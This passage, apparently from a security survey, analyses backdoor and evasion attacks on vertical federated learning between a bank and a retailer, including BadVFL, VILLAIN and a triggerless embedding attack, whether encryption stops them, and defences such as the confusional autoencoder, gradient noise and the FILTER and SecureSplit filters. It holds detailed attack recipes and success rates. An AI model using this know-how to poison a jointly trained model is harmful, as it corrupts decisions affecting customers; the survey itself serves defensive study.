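Naseri and colleagues' attack is also called BadVFL and also dates from 2023, but it is unrelated to Xuan and colleagues' attack. The attacker collects a small set of labelled or partly labelled examples that resemble the training data and cover its classes, runs them through its own bottom model, and trains a classifier on the resulting embeddings. It then uses this classifier in place of the bank's top model to label its training samples.

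The attacker then chooses a source class, such as "defaulted", and a target class. It places the trigger in the part of its input that most influences the prediction, and trains its bottom model so that source samples with the trigger get embeddings close to those of the target class. With $G_k$ for the bottom model and $\delta$ for the trigger, the goal is to minimise

$$\sum_i \left\| G_k(\theta_k, x_i^{s}+\delta) - G_k(\theta_k, x_i^{t}) \right\|^2, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

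where $x_i^s$ comes from the source class, $x_i^t$ from the target class, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the attacker perturbs training samples of the source class or of the target class. The aim in both cases is to make their embeddings hard to tell apart.) On CIFAR-10 with two parties, Naseri and colleagues report a success rate of 85% for randomly chosen classes and a four-point loss of main task accuracy. With the best choice of classes, the success rate was 89% and the loss five points.

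The attacker can do almost all of this under encryption, because its features, bottom model and embeddings are all on its own machines. It may need to adapt one step, since Liu, Lou and colleagues describe the attack as using the returned gradients to find the most influential part of the input. If those gradients were encrypted, the attacker could use the gradients of its stand-in classifier instead, though the trigger might be less well placed. The conclusion that the attack largely survives encryption is deduced from this reasoning.

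*Backdoor Attack Against Split Neural Network-Based Vertical Federated Learning* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024) considers two parties, one of which holds the labels but too few features. According to Liu, Lou and colleagues, the attacker builds its trigger from the densest region of a group of similar embeddings. It finds this region with the mean-shift algorithm, which repeatedly moves a point to the average of its neighbours until the point stops moving. The attacker then scales up the result to give the trigger more influence on the joint prediction.

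Zhao and colleagues note that this attack requires several known samples of the target class but doesn't require the attacker to infer any more labels. Everything else it needs comes from the attacker's own embeddings. Encrypting the returned gradients should therefore make no difference, and encrypting the embeddings would only hide the trigger from the bank, though this too is a deduction.

Colluding participants can pool their data. In *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (2025), the attackers infer labels locally. They use a variational autoencoder, a network that learns a compressed representation of the data, and train it to place samples of the same class close together. The attack uses nothing from the server, because relying on the server's messages could give it a chance to defend itself while the attackers are still inferring labels. Encryption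 would therefore hinder the attack no more than it hinders honest training. The 2026 journal version reports much higher success rates than other recent attacks at the same main task accuracy. *Silent Poisoning* (2026) similarly steers the attacker's embeddings towards those of the target class, and adds a constraint meant to keep them statistically ordinary.

*Backdoor Attack on Encryption-Protected Vertical Federated Learning* (Chen et al., 2025) describes an attack called BAEVFL. Zhao and colleagues classify it as an attack in which the attacker knows some target-class samples and infers other labels from embeddings. Such an attacker doesn't need to read the gradient of any single sample, so it is plausible that the attack works despite encryption, as the title implies.

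Of the nine attacks that Zhao and colleagues compare, three infer labels from gradients, three infer them from embeddings, and three assume that the attacker already has enough target-class samples. In some versions of HijackVFL, one of the embedding attacks, the attacker also sees the probabilities that the finished model outputs. Encrypting the training messages would not hide these probabilities if the bank chose to share its predictions.

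Zhao and colleagues also found that the gradients separate the classes only early in training, while the embeddings are uninformative until the bottom model has learned useful features. Encryption could therefore delay an attacker until its embeddings improve. This might not protect the bank for long, because Bai and colleagues needed two to nine passes through the data to establish a stable backdoor, depending on the dataset.

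Running the bottom model under secret sharing would leave the retailer with no readable embeddings to cluster, so it could not get labels this way. However, running the model like this is practical only for small models.

### Attacks that begin at prediction time

In the triggerless attack of Liu, Lou and colleagues, published in February 2026, the attacker does not tamper with training and only records its own embeddings. It also has a few labelled examples, just one per class in the main experiments. It carries out the attack once the model is in use.

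1. The attacker clusters the embeddings it recorded near the end of training, and uses its labelled examples to decide which class each cluster represents.
2. It finds the centre of the target-class cluster, $c_\tau$.
3. It multiplies the centre by an amplification factor $\eta$, to outweigh the honest parties.
4. It adds random noise $\delta$, so that repeated attacks don't all use the same vector.
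5. When a customer it wants to misclassify comes up, it sends the result in place of the customer's real embedding:

$$\tilde H = \eta\, c_\tau + \delta$$

Suppose the bank's and the retailer's embeddings are combined by a fixed sum, whose first entry is the score for "repaid". The bank's embedding for a likely defaulter is (−1.0, 1.5), and repayers' embeddings at the retailer centre on (1.0, −1.0). If the retailer sends that centre unchanged, the sum is (0, 0.5), and the model gives a 38% chance of repayment. If the retailer multiplies the centre by $\eta = 1.5$ and adds no noise, the sum is (0.5, 0), and the chance rises to 62%.

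Liu, Lou and colleagues recommend an amplification factor slightly above the ratio of honest passive parties to attackers, which is a little over 3 when one of four passive parties is malicious. Success usually fell sharply once the factor exceeded twice that ratio. The noise worked best with a mean of zero and a standard deviation half that of the embeddings. An attacker can apply the method to any customer, or first compare each embedding with the recorded centres and attack only customers who look like defaulters.

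With four passive parties on MNIST, the new attack succeeded on 94% of the manipulated samples, while VILLAIN, BadVFL (by Naseri and colleagues) and He and colleagues' attack each succeeded on about 2%. On CINIC-10, another set of small photographs in ten classes, the new attack reached 92% with four passive parties in one experiment. With 32 parties, it still reached 54%, although the attacker supplied only one of the 32 embeddings.

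The very low success rates for the other attacks should be treated with caution. Bai and colleagues had reported a 100% success rate for VILLAIN with four participants on MNIST, and 99% on CIFAR-10, where Liu, Lou and colleagues measured 8%. One likely reason for the gap is that the inferred labels were less accurate. In the new comparison, all four attacks identified labels with almost the same accuracy, about 55% on MNIST, whereas VILLAIN's own search was 95% accurate with four participants. The near-identical figures suggest that the comparison used a common label-inference step instead of VILLAIN's gradient test. If so, the results show how VILLAIN's trigger performs with poor labels, which may be all it has under encryption, and are weak evidence of how VILLAIN performs when it can read the gradients.

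The triggerless attack tolerates poor labels much better because it uses only the centre of a cluster, and mislabelled samples shift a centre less than they interfere with planting a trigger. All four attacks came close to 100% on Criteo, a dataset of online advertisements, so that result doesn't distinguish between them. The Criteo model classified more than 99% of target-class training samples correctly but was only 78% accurate overall, which suggests that it tended to predict the target class even without an attack.

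An attacker can succeed even more often by altering its own model. When Liu, Lou and colleagues added one fully connected layer to the attacker's bottom model, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 85% to nearly 100%. This change departs from the agreed training procedure, but the other parties cannot see it.

Encryption should not stop the triggerless attack, with or without the extra layer. This is a deduction from the steps above, because encryption was not among the nine defences Liu, Lou and colleagues tested. The attacker uses returned gradients only to train its bottom model as usual. At prediction time, it can encrypt a false embedding as easily as a true one, and a bank that can't read the embedding can't check whether it is unusually large.

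Whether this counts as a backdoor is debatable, because the attacker plants nothing in the model and only gives it a misleading input. Security researchers usually call that an evasion attack. Liu, Lou and colleagues argue that vertical learning makes a trigger unnecessary, and that their attack achieves the same goal as one that plants a trigger.

The practical result for the bank is much the same as with a backdoor, but "evasion" is the more accurate name for this attack. In principle, securing the training process can prevent a backdoor, and retraining the model without the poisoned data can remove one. Neither measure would help against false embeddings sent to a model that has no backdoor.

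### Protocol levels in the 2022 survey

Liu, Kang and colleagues' survey has a table of attacks that includes protocol levels, with higher levels for protocols that reveal less. The untargeted attacks in the table include adversarial attacks, which slightly change a party's input, at level P-1; Graph-Fraudster, an attack on graph models, at P-2; and the "missing attack", in which a party's contribution is absent, at P-3.

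This ordering makes sense because an attacker needs some information to design an effective perturbation but none to withhold a message. By the same logic, VILLAIN, LFBA and the BadVFL of Xuan and colleagues belong at P-1 because they need readable per-sample gradients. The embedding attacks and the triggerless attack could withstand stronger protection. These placements are deductions, since the survey first appeared before any of these attacks. A level also describes the conditions under which an attack is known to work, and a resourceful attacker may be able to adapt the attack to a stricter protocol.

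### Graphs, trees and logistic regression

Some vertical systems train graph neural networks, which use the links between records as well as the records themselves. For example, a bank might link customers who transfer money to each other. Bai and colleagues warn that VILLAIN may not work on such models, because the parties exchange different information. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *Backdoor Attack on Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network Learning* (2025), present BVG, an attack designed for these models. Its triggers reach a target through several steps in the graph, and the attacker needs to know only four records of the target class. The abstract reports a success rate of nearly 100% on three datasets and three types of graph model. An attacker who knows four such records would not need to infer labels from gradients, but encryption might still weaken BVG if the attacker relies on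 returned gradients to design the triggers.

The comparisons by Zhao and colleagues and by Liu, Lou and colleagues include no backdoor attack on encrypted decision trees or logistic regression. This is weak evidence that none exists, because Zhao and colleagues chose to study only neural networks. Even without a published attack, these models may not be safe, because a retailer could still alter the encrypted multipliers in logistic regression or report false totals for a tree.

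The prediction-time attack is even easier to transfer. In logistic regression, the joint score is the sum of the two parties' contributions. If the bank's part is −2 and the retailer reports +5 instead of its true −1, the predicted chance of repayment rises from about 5% to 95%. In a decision tree, the retailer can misreport which branch an applicant belongs to whenever the tree tests one of its features. It has less influence in a tree because it can only choose among the existing branches and may not know which one leads to approval.

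### Information needed for each attack

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Would encryption stop it? | Basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient replacement by Liu, Zou and colleagues | Known target-class samples; encrypted gradients to copy | No | Analysed by its authors and tested, probably in simulation |
| VILLAIN by Bai and colleagues | One target-class sample; lengths of per-sample gradients | Yes, unless the attacker gets labels another way | Deduced |
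| BadVFL by Xuan and colleagues | One target-class sample; directions of per-sample gradients | Yes, unless the attacker gets labels another way | Deduced |
| LFBA by Shen and colleagues | Per-sample gradients; no labels, according to its authors | Yes, unless the attacker groups samples another way | Deduced |
| BadVFL by Naseri and colleagues | A small labelled set; its own embeddings | Largely no; it may have to place the trigger differently | Deduced |
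| Embedding attack by He and colleagues | Several target-class samples; its own embeddings | No | Deduced |
| Cooperative attack in *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* | The colluding parties' own data | No | Deduced |
| BAEVFL by Chen and colleagues | Some target-class samples; its own embeddings | Probably not | Deduced from its stated setting and the classification by Zhao and colleagues |
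| BVG by Yang and colleagues | Four target-class records | Uncertain; it depends on how the attacker designs the triggers | Deduced |
| Triggerless attack by Liu, Lou and colleagues | One labelled sample per class; its own embeddings | No | Deduced |

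## Can the active party block the attack by disguising labels or gradients?

The bank can alter a gradient before encrypting it, although it cannot control what the retailer does with the encrypted gradient afterward. It can compute the gradient from false labels, add noise, or delete most of the entries. Several of these measures weakened gradient replacement in tests, but they offer much less protection against an attacker who poisons records that it already knows belong to the target class.

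### The confusional autoencoder

Liu, Zou and colleagues proposed a way to disguise labels, called the confusional autoencoder, in the same 2021 paper as their attacks. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns its input into another form, and the decoder tries to recover the original input, which here is a class label.

1. Before joint training, the bank generates random labels $y$, each with a 1 at one class and 0 elsewhere. It needs no customer data for this.
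2. The encoder turns each label into a false label $\tilde y$, a list of probabilities over the classes. The decoder turns $\tilde y$ back into an estimate $\hat y$ of the true label.
3. The bank adjusts both networks to minimise the loss below.
4. During joint training, the bank encodes each customer's true label and computes the gradient from the false one.
5. To make a prediction, the bank passes the joint model's output through the decoder and picks the most probable class.

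The loss has three terms:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(y, \hat y) \;-\; \lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}(y, \tilde y) \;-\; \lambda_2\,\mathrm{Entropy}(\tilde y)$$

CE is cross-entropy, which is large when two labels disagree. The first term favours accurate decoding. The second has a minus sign, so it favours false labels that differ from the true ones. Entropy measures how evenly a label spreads its probability, so the third term favours false labels that cover several classes. This spread is the "confusion", and $\lambda_2$ sets its strength.

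Each class has one true label, so the trained encoder amounts to a fixed table. An idealised table for three loan outcomes might look like this:

| True label | False label, no confusion | False label, with confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid on time | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Repaid late | (0, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0, 0.5) |
| Defaulted | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

With a soft label, the per-sample gradient becomes $S_j - \tilde y_j$ for every class $j$. Suppose the joint model's output for a customer who repaid on time is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The true label would give the gradient (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3), but the confused label (0, 0.5, 0.5) gives (0.2, 0, −0.2), and applying the sign rule to that gives "defaulted". If the bank has the softmax output in encrypted form, it can subtract 0.5 from an entry in the same way it would subtract 1, so it can use the disguise in the encrypted protocol without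 any change for the retailer.

The method is more constrained with two classes. The entropy term pushes both false labels towards (0.5, 0.5), but the decoder could not distinguish them if both reached that point, so the bank has to use something like (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). Early in training, when the model's output is still close to (0.5, 0.5), the gradients are near (0.1, −0.1) for customers in one class and (−0.1, 0.1) for those in the other. A retailer that solves for these gradients and knows that one particular customer repaid can sort all the customers into the two classes.

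### Why a label swap does not stop gradient replacement

When $\lambda_2$ is zero, the encoder only swaps class names. This defeats an attacker who infers labels from gradient signs and assumes they are the true labels, but it doesn't stop gradient replacement, which doesn't require inferring labels from gradients. If the bank's false label for "repaid" is "defaulted", the gradient of a known repayer pushes the model towards "defaulted". The retailer copies that gradient onto its marked records, and the joint model learns to output "defaulted" for the trigger. The decoder then turns this output back into "repaid", as the attacker wanted. Liu, Zou and colleagues give the same explanation for why the backdoor still succeeds without confusion.

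Confusion does not remove this problem in principle. The encoder gives all target-class customers the same soft label, so a copied gradient still carries the disguised target. In the experiments, however, the backdoor weakens as $\lambda_2$ grows. A likely reason is that the attacker can no longer succeed by making its embedding larger.

Suppose the embeddings are combined by a fixed sum and the customer defaulted. With ordinary labels, the bank's embedding might be (−1, −1, 2) and the retailer's false one (2, −1, −1), which gives "repaid on time" a probability of 49%. If the retailer triples its embedding, the probability rises to 99.7%. With the confused labels in the table, the embeddings might instead be (1, 1, −2) and (−2, 1, 1). Tripling the retailer's embedding now gives an output of about (0, 0.95, 0.05), but the confused label for "repaid on time" is (0, 0.5, 0.5). The output is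 almost midway between the confused labels for "repaid on time" and "defaulted", so the decoder could return either. Further scaling does not help the retailer, because it leaves the difference between the second and third scores unchanged.

An attacker could still succeed by matching the balanced output more closely. To do that for arbitrary applicants, it would need to know a lot about the bank's embeddings and false labels.

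### Backdoor tests

Liu, Zou and colleagues tested the autoencoder against gradient replacement with $\lambda_2$ between 0.05 and 2, and compared it with two simpler defences, noise and sparsification. For noise, they shrank any gradient longer than 0.2 and then added random numbers with a standard deviation between 0.001 and 0.1. For sparsification, they set the smallest 99.0% to 99.9% of gradient entries to zero.

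The autoencoder reduced the attack success rate about as much as noise did and preserved more main task accuracy. With sparsification, the backdoor kept working and main task accuracy fell.

When three passive parties colluded in a stronger attack, the autoencoder lowered the success rate about as far as it did for a single attacker, and it again beat the alternatives. The single-attacker CIFAR test used only 20 marked test images, so small differences between the defences in that test mean little. The attackers also did not try to adapt to the disguise.

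### Label inference tests

The disguise also hinders an attacker who uses gradient inversion to work out labels from batch averages. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with batches of 2,048.

| Defence | Labels recovered | Main task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 81.5% |
| Laplacian noise | 14.4% | 46.9% |
| Sparsification | 87.4% | 18.2% |
| Discrete gradients | 89.0% | 71.1% |
| Autoencoder, $\lambda_2 = 0$ | 29.7% | 80.4% |
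| Autoencoder, $\lambda_2 = 0.5$ | 26.3% | 80.6% |
| Autoencoder, $\lambda_2 = 1$ | 24.7% | 80.3% |
| Autoencoder with discrete gradients | 6.0% to 6.1% | 72.5% to 79.1% |

To produce discrete gradients, the bank rounds each gradient entry to one of a few fixed levels, 12 in this test. Rounding alone barely affects gradient inversion because it largely preserves the signs.

The autoencoder lowers accuracy by about one point, far less than the other defences do. But the recovery rate counts only labels that the attacker names correctly, and simply swapping the labels makes every name wrong without hiding which customers are in the same class. An attacker who knows one member of the target class can find the rest. Liu, Zou and colleagues compared the recovered labels with the true ones and found this pattern when the autoencoder had no entropy term. Adding the term spread the attacker's guesses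 for each class over several labels.

The paper is inconsistent about how confusion affects the recovery rate. In its table, the rate falls from 29.7% to 24.7% as $\lambda_2$ rises, but its discussion describes an increase and attributes it to softer labels being more likely to point to the true class. If the discussion is right, the bank has to choose between protecting its labels and weakening the backdoor.

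### Attackers who know some labels

Liu, Zou and colleagues state that they did not design the autoencoder for attackers who know enough labels to learn how their own data relate to the classes. Fu and colleagues' model completion attack learns this from a few labelled examples. With 40 labelled examples on CIFAR-10, the passive version recovered 69.8% of the labels without a defence and 64% to 66% against the autoencoder. Discrete gradients alone lowered label recovery to 25.2%, but main task accuracy fell from 81.1% to 67.1%. Combining the two defences at $\lambda_2 = 0.5$ lowered recovery to 31.7% and kept accuracy at 79.3%. The active version, in which the attacker also manipulates its own training, still recovered 64.0% of the labels against the same combination.

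*FILTER* (Hu, Chen and Wang, 2026) gives a stricter limit, saying that the autoencoder relies on the attacker knowing no label information and can otherwise fail. It cites He and colleagues' 2024 embedding attack as evidence. That requirement is too strict, because the attacker in the 2021 backdoor tests already knew ten target-class samples. The abstract of He and colleagues' paper reports success rates of up to 94% and resistance to anomaly detection, but it does not mention the autoencoder.

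How the attack works nevertheless supports the claim. The attacker replaces its embeddings for a few known target-class customers with a trigger vector and leaves the returned gradients alone. The bank's top model learns to associate the trigger with whatever false label stands for the target class, and the decoder later converts the model's output back into that class. This should work with any fixed table of false labels, however confused, because the bank trains the model to produce the right soft output. The same reasoning applies to VILLAIN's poisoning step if the attacker has found enough target-class samples by other means.

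The triggerless attack gets around disguised labels in a different way. Customers of the same class share a false label, so training still gives them similar embeddings, and the attacker only needs the centre of the right group of embeddings. Liu, Lou and colleagues tested their attack against existing defences, including the autoencoder, and report that these gave limited protection.

### A trainable top model

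Liu, Yi and Chen (2020) recommended that the active party train its own top model, because this obscures the labels and improves accuracy. With this defence, the backdoor failed on MNIST, even though the attacker used random embeddings, but it succeeded on NUS-WIDE.

The paper does not explain the difference, but it may come from the triggers. On NUS-WIDE, 82% of the marked training samples were animals, so a single copied gradient could move most of them toward the target class. On MNIST, the marked digits came from all ten classes. With a trainable top model, the direction that moves one digit toward the target class may be wrong for another.

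A trainable top model generally helps defences, but it is not reliable. When Zou, Gu and colleagues compared fixed and trainable top models in VFLAIR, defences tended to work better with the trainable ones. They found a similar benefit from FedBCD, a training scheme in which parties make five local updates for each exchange of messages.

A bank that cannot read the retailer's embeddings would struggle to use this defence. An extra nonlinear layer raises the same problem as softmax, and the same workarounds apply.

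### Gradient noise

Adding noise is easier to fit into encrypted training, since the bank can encrypt a random number and add it to an encrypted gradient. Liu, Yi and Chen tested noise on NUS-WIDE with a trainable top model and repeated the experiment 20 times. Noise with a variance above 0.05 clearly weakened the backdoor but also reduced main task accuracy. Limiting the length of the gradients was less effective than adding noise, although in theory it should counter an attacker who amplifies them.

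Adding noise to the gradients hurts the attacker more than honest participants because honest training averages the noise out. Noise with a variance of 0.05 has a standard deviation of about 0.22, which falls to about 0.03 when averaged over a batch of 64 samples. An attacker who copies one noisy gradient onto every marked record repeats the same error each time and amplifies it along with the gradient's signal.

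The attacker can reduce this disadvantage by averaging the gradients of ten known samples, which cuts the noise by a factor of about three and requires only adding and scaling ciphertexts. Noise affects label shifting even less, because the attacker adds exact constants to each marked record's own gradient. The noise therefore differs from record to record and averages out as usual. However, it could still stop the attacker from inferring the labels that label shifting requires.

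Some later attacks do not depend on the returned gradients. *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* reports that noise disrupted label inference in earlier attacks, which compare gradients, but not in its own attack.

The right amount of noise is also hard to choose. Zhao and colleagues point out that gradients differ in size between datasets, so a level that suits one may be too weak or too damaging on another. Averaged over their nine attacks, noise lowered main task performance by 22 to 28 points on three of five datasets and by only one or two points on the others. The best result was on the two-class version of NUS-WIDE, where the average attack success rate fell from 82.8% to 54.4%, close to the 50% expected from a perfect model without a backdoor.

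### Why the results on sparsification disagree

Liu, Yi and Chen found in 2020 that sparsification weakened the backdoor on NUS-WIDE without reducing main task accuracy. In 2021, Liu, Zou and colleagues, a team that included two of the same researchers, found that it worked less well than either noise or the autoencoder, though the two studies differed in at least three ways.

The first difference is that in the 2020 paper, the active party kept the deleted entries and added them up locally for later use. The 2021 paper does not describe this step, and its accuracy of 18.2% on CIFAR-10 suggests that the deleted information was lost, which would account for the damage to the main task.

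The backdoor may have survived because the attack had also changed. In the 2020 version, the attacker copied the gradient of a known sample whose embedding was genuine. That gradient shrinks during training, so sparsification can turn it into zeros, which amplification cannot restore. In the 2021 version, the attacker sends a marked embedding in place of the known sample's own. Until the model has learned the backdoor, this embedding conflicts with the target label and produces a large gradient, such as (−0.8, 0.8). Sparsification keeps the largest entries, so it tends to preserve the gradients the attacker wants to copy.

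Finally, the 2020 paper recommends combining sparsification with a trainable top model, whereas the 2021 attack was tested against a fixed one. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2020 experiments also included a fixed top model.

Later results are closer to those of 2021. Zou, Gu and colleagues found that sparsification worked well against most label inference attacks but was unsatisfactory against gradient replacement. Zhao and colleagues, who did not test gradient replacement, found that sparsification lowered the average attack success rate by 0.4 to 10 points, depending on the dataset.

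Encryption can prevent this defence or strengthen it, depending on which messages are encrypted. The bank has to see the gradients to find the small entries, so it must be able to read the embeddings. If it then encrypts the sparsified gradients, the retailer cannot tell a useful ciphertext from an encrypted zero and may copy the wrong one. But the retailer can add up the ciphertexts of all its known samples, so that the sum includes any gradient that survives sparsification.

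### Mutual information regularisation

Another approach limits how much of the retailer's embedding reaches the prediction. Zou, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Mutual Information Regularization for Vertical Federated Learning*, place an additional encoder and decoder on the bank's side, between the retailer's embedding $H$ and the top model. This encoder does not output a fixed vector. It calculates a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the bank draws

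$$T = \mu + \varepsilon\,\sigma$$

where $\varepsilon$ is fresh random noise. The decoder passes a version of $T$ to the top model, and the bank trains the whole system to minimise

$$\ell + \lambda\, I(H, T)$$

Here $I(H,T)$ is the mutual information between the embedding and $T$, which measures how much one reveals about the other. In practice the bank can only approximate it. The penalty encourages the model to keep information that helps predict the labels and discard other details, ideally including a trigger.

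Zou, Liu and Zhang tested their method against gradient replacement on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and compared it with two kinds of noise, with sparsification, and with RVFR, a defence designed for robustness attacks. Their method had the lowest attack success rate at high main task accuracy. With three colluding attackers, it still did much better than noise and sparsification, but about as well as RVFR.

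The penalty explains only part of the drop in the attack's success rate, because the extra layers alone lowered it considerably when $\lambda$ was zero. These layers in effect turn a fixed top model into a trainable one. The paper also proves an upper limit on how much a manipulated embedding can change the information that $T$ carries about the true label. The limit falls as the penalty reduces the mutual information, but it includes a constant that the penalty cannot remove, so it does not guarantee that a backdoor will fail.

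A trigger that predicts the label is also hard to discard. In clean-label attacks the trigger does predict the label, so the training objective favors keeping it. The tests of gradient replacement do not establish how well the method works against these attacks.

### Comparing the defences

Zou, Gu and colleagues rank defences in VFLAIR with a single score. If $a$ is the attack success rate and $d$ is the loss of main task accuracy, both as fractions, the score is

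$$\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}a^2+\tfrac{1}{2}d^2}}$$

A perfect defence scores 1. Gradient replacement is the only targeted backdoor in the benchmark, so each score also implies a maximum success rate for that attack, which it would reach if the defence did not reduce accuracy. The table shows selected settings on NUS-WIDE, where the undefended system had a fixed top model.

| Defence | Score | Maximum attack success rate |
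|---|---|---|
| Mutual information regularisation, $\lambda = 10{,}000$ | 0.733 | 51% |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.1 | 0.728 | 53% |
| Laplacian noise, strength 0.1 | 0.726 | 53% |
| Confusional autoencoder, $\lambda_2 = 1$ | 0.683 | 66% |
| Autoencoder with discrete gradients, $\lambda_2 = 0$ | 0.682 | 66% |
| Sparsification, 99% dropped | 0.642 | 79% |

Even against the best of these defences, the attack seems to have succeeded about half the time. The true rate could be as low as 30% only if the defence had lowered main task accuracy by 42 points. The autoencoder did worse than noise here, contrary to the 2021 results, and discrete gradients did not improve it.

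Mutual information regularisation also performed well across the benchmark's other attacks and datasets. However, Tianyuan Zou is first author of both the paper on that method and the benchmark, and joint first author of the autoencoder paper. The later comparison by Zhao and colleagues, a separate team, covers noise and sparsification but not mutual information regularisation or the autoencoder.

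## Can the active party detect or remove poisoned embeddings?

Disguising labels and adding noise to gradients does little to stop an attacker that sends poisoned embeddings for customers it already knows are in the target class. The bank can look for poisoned embeddings if it can read them. Some defences discard or relabel suspicious embeddings during training, while others repair the top model after training or check each embedding at prediction time.

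Poisoned embeddings are harder to detect than poisoned updates in horizontal federated learning, where every client trains the same model and the server can compare their updates directly. Embeddings computed from different features cannot be compared this way, as Cho, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *VFLIP*.

### Filtering during training

FILTER, which Hu and colleagues published in March 2026, assumes that the attacker knows many labels and may start poisoning at any time. The bank therefore trains normally until near the end, then applies two filters, starting at pass 85 of 100 in the experiments.

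The first filter looks for near-copies. In He and colleagues' attack, the bank receives almost the same trigger vector for many customers with the same label. For each party and each class, the bank measures the distance between embeddings

$$d_{ij} = \|H_i^k - H_j^k\|$$

and groups those less than 0.001 apart. It then gives random labels to the party's largest group, so that the top model can't link the repeated vector to one class.

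The second filter targets triggers added to otherwise genuine embeddings, as in VILLAIN. It relies on a backdoored model fitting poisoned samples unusually well, because the trigger makes them easy to classify.

1. The bank creates a second top model with random weights. At first it trains this model only on the 15% of each batch with the highest loss under the original top model, since these samples are the least likely to be poisoned.
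2. From the next pass on, it scores every sample by comparing its loss $\ell_i$ under the original model with its loss $\ell'_i$ under the second one:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\ell_i}{|\ell_i - \ell'_i|}$$

3. It trains the second model on the highest-scoring samples, and increases their share of the batch from 15% to almost 90% by pass 98.
4. In the last passes, it also trains the second model on the lowest-scoring 10% with shuffled labels, to unlearn any remaining link between the trigger and the target class.
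5. It uses the second model for all predictions.

For example, a poisoned record might have a loss of 0.02 under the original model and 2.00 under the second, which gives a score of about 0.01. An ordinary record with losses of 0.30 and 0.40 scores 3. But an honest record can also score low if its loss under the original model is very small. With 3% of samples poisoned, as in the experiments, at least seven in ten of the suspects are honest. Hu and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because the second model misclassifies low-scoring samples anyway.

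The tests of FILTER used two parties, each holding half the features. "BadVFL" here is the attack by Naseri and colleagues, and "Mask" overwrites part of each embedding with a fixed pattern. The table gives attack success rates without and with FILTER.

| Attack | Bank Marketing | German Credit | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 99.5% → 0.0% | 69.0% → 9.0% | 100% → 10.4% | 91.0% → 10.5% | 93.6% → 3.9% |
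| He and colleagues | 100% → 0.0% | 100% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 0.0% | 94.0% → 0.2% | 93.7% → 0.1% |
| BadVFL | 77.8% → 0.0% | 42.0% → 11.0% | 45.9% → 27.3% | 73.1% → 23.3% | 93.6% → 32.3% |
| Mask | 100% → 0.0% | 100% → 2.0% | 100% → 0.0% | 88.7% → 17.4% | 92.9% → 9.4% |

Main task accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points. With four or eight parties on the two photograph datasets, no attack succeeded more than 23% of the time. The 0% attack success rates on Bank Marketing may be weaker evidence for FILTER than they seem, however. About 89% of the customers in that dataset belong to one class, and accuracy with FILTER was 88.1% or 88.2% in every test, so the model may have predicted the larger class for everyone.

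BadVFL was the hardest attack to stop. Hu and colleagues suggest that the second filter works less well against weak attacks, because their poisoned samples don't have unusually low losses. The two filters work against different attacks. Without the first filter, He and colleagues' attack succeeded on 85% of CIFAR-10 samples, and without the unlearning step, VILLAIN succeeded on 55%.

An attacker might avoid the first filter by adding enough noise to keep its vectors more than 0.001 apart. The paper doesn't test an attacker that adjusts its noise to the threshold, but it reports that noise made He and colleagues' attack fail on every dataset except CIFAR-10, so enough noise to avoid the filter may also make the attack fail. Starting the attack at pass 90, or stopping it at pass 97, did not help the attacker.

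The same experiments suggest, as expected, that disguised labels fail against well-informed attackers. With the confusional autoencoder in place, VILLAIN still succeeded on 81% of CIFAR-10 samples, and accuracy fell from 72% to 64%. The attack by He and colleagues succeeded on only 6%, but accuracy dropped to 42%.

*SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) filters embeddings in every training round without using labels or losses. The bank combines all the parties' embeddings for a sample into one vector and compares it with the other samples' vectors.

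1. UMAP, a method that compresses data while keeping close neighbours together, reduces each vector to two numbers.
2. A polynomial transformation expands these back to the original length, which exaggerates the differences that remain.
3. The bank takes the median of each coordinate as the centre, and finds the smallest radius $R$ that contains half the samples.
4. It keeps the samples within a slightly larger radius and discards the rest:

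$$R_{\text{adp}} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha + \sigma}\right) R$$

Here $\sigma$ is the variance of the transformed embeddings and $\alpha$ is a constant, set to 1.5. Poisoning tends to increase the variance, so the bank becomes stricter when the embeddings are more spread out. In what the paper calls majority voting, the majority of samples, rather than of parties, determines what counts as normal.

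Dou and colleagues report that, with one malicious party out of four and 1% of embeddings poisoned, SecureSplit reduced the success rates of five attacks across four image datasets from 43–94% to at most 9%. One of the attacks was designed against SecureSplit. The attacker knows the centre and radius and searches for the strongest trigger that stays inside, but succeeded at most 8% of the time. The transformation is essential, since VILLAIN still succeeded 67% of the time when the same radius test was applied to the original embeddings.

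Some of these results are hard to explain. The undefended model reached 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10, although the paper describes its bottom models as four-layer fully connected networks, which are poorly suited to photographs. Cho and colleagues reached only 75% to 77% with the same number of parties and VGG19, a much deeper network built for images. SecureSplit has been tested only on image datasets with ten classes. On loan data where one customer in ten defaults, the unpoisoned embeddings of defaulters might lie far from the median, and the filter could discard them even though the bank most needs to learn from those customers.

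### Repairing the top model after training

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning*, try to reconstruct the trigger after training. The active party examines each class in turn, using the stored training embeddings and a small set of clean samples, equal to 5% of the training data in the experiments.

1. It selects the training samples whose true label is $c$ and which the model also assigns to $c$. This agreement is the "label consistency" in the title.
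2. It splits their embeddings into two clusters and treats the smaller one, $P_c$, as suspect.
3. It estimates a trigger by subtracting the average clean embedding of the class from the average suspect embedding:

$$\hat\delta_c = \operatorname{mean}(H_i : i \in P_c) - \operatorname{mean}(H_j : j \in V_c)$$

4. It adds $\hat\delta_c$ to clean samples from the other classes and counts how many the model now assigns to $c$.

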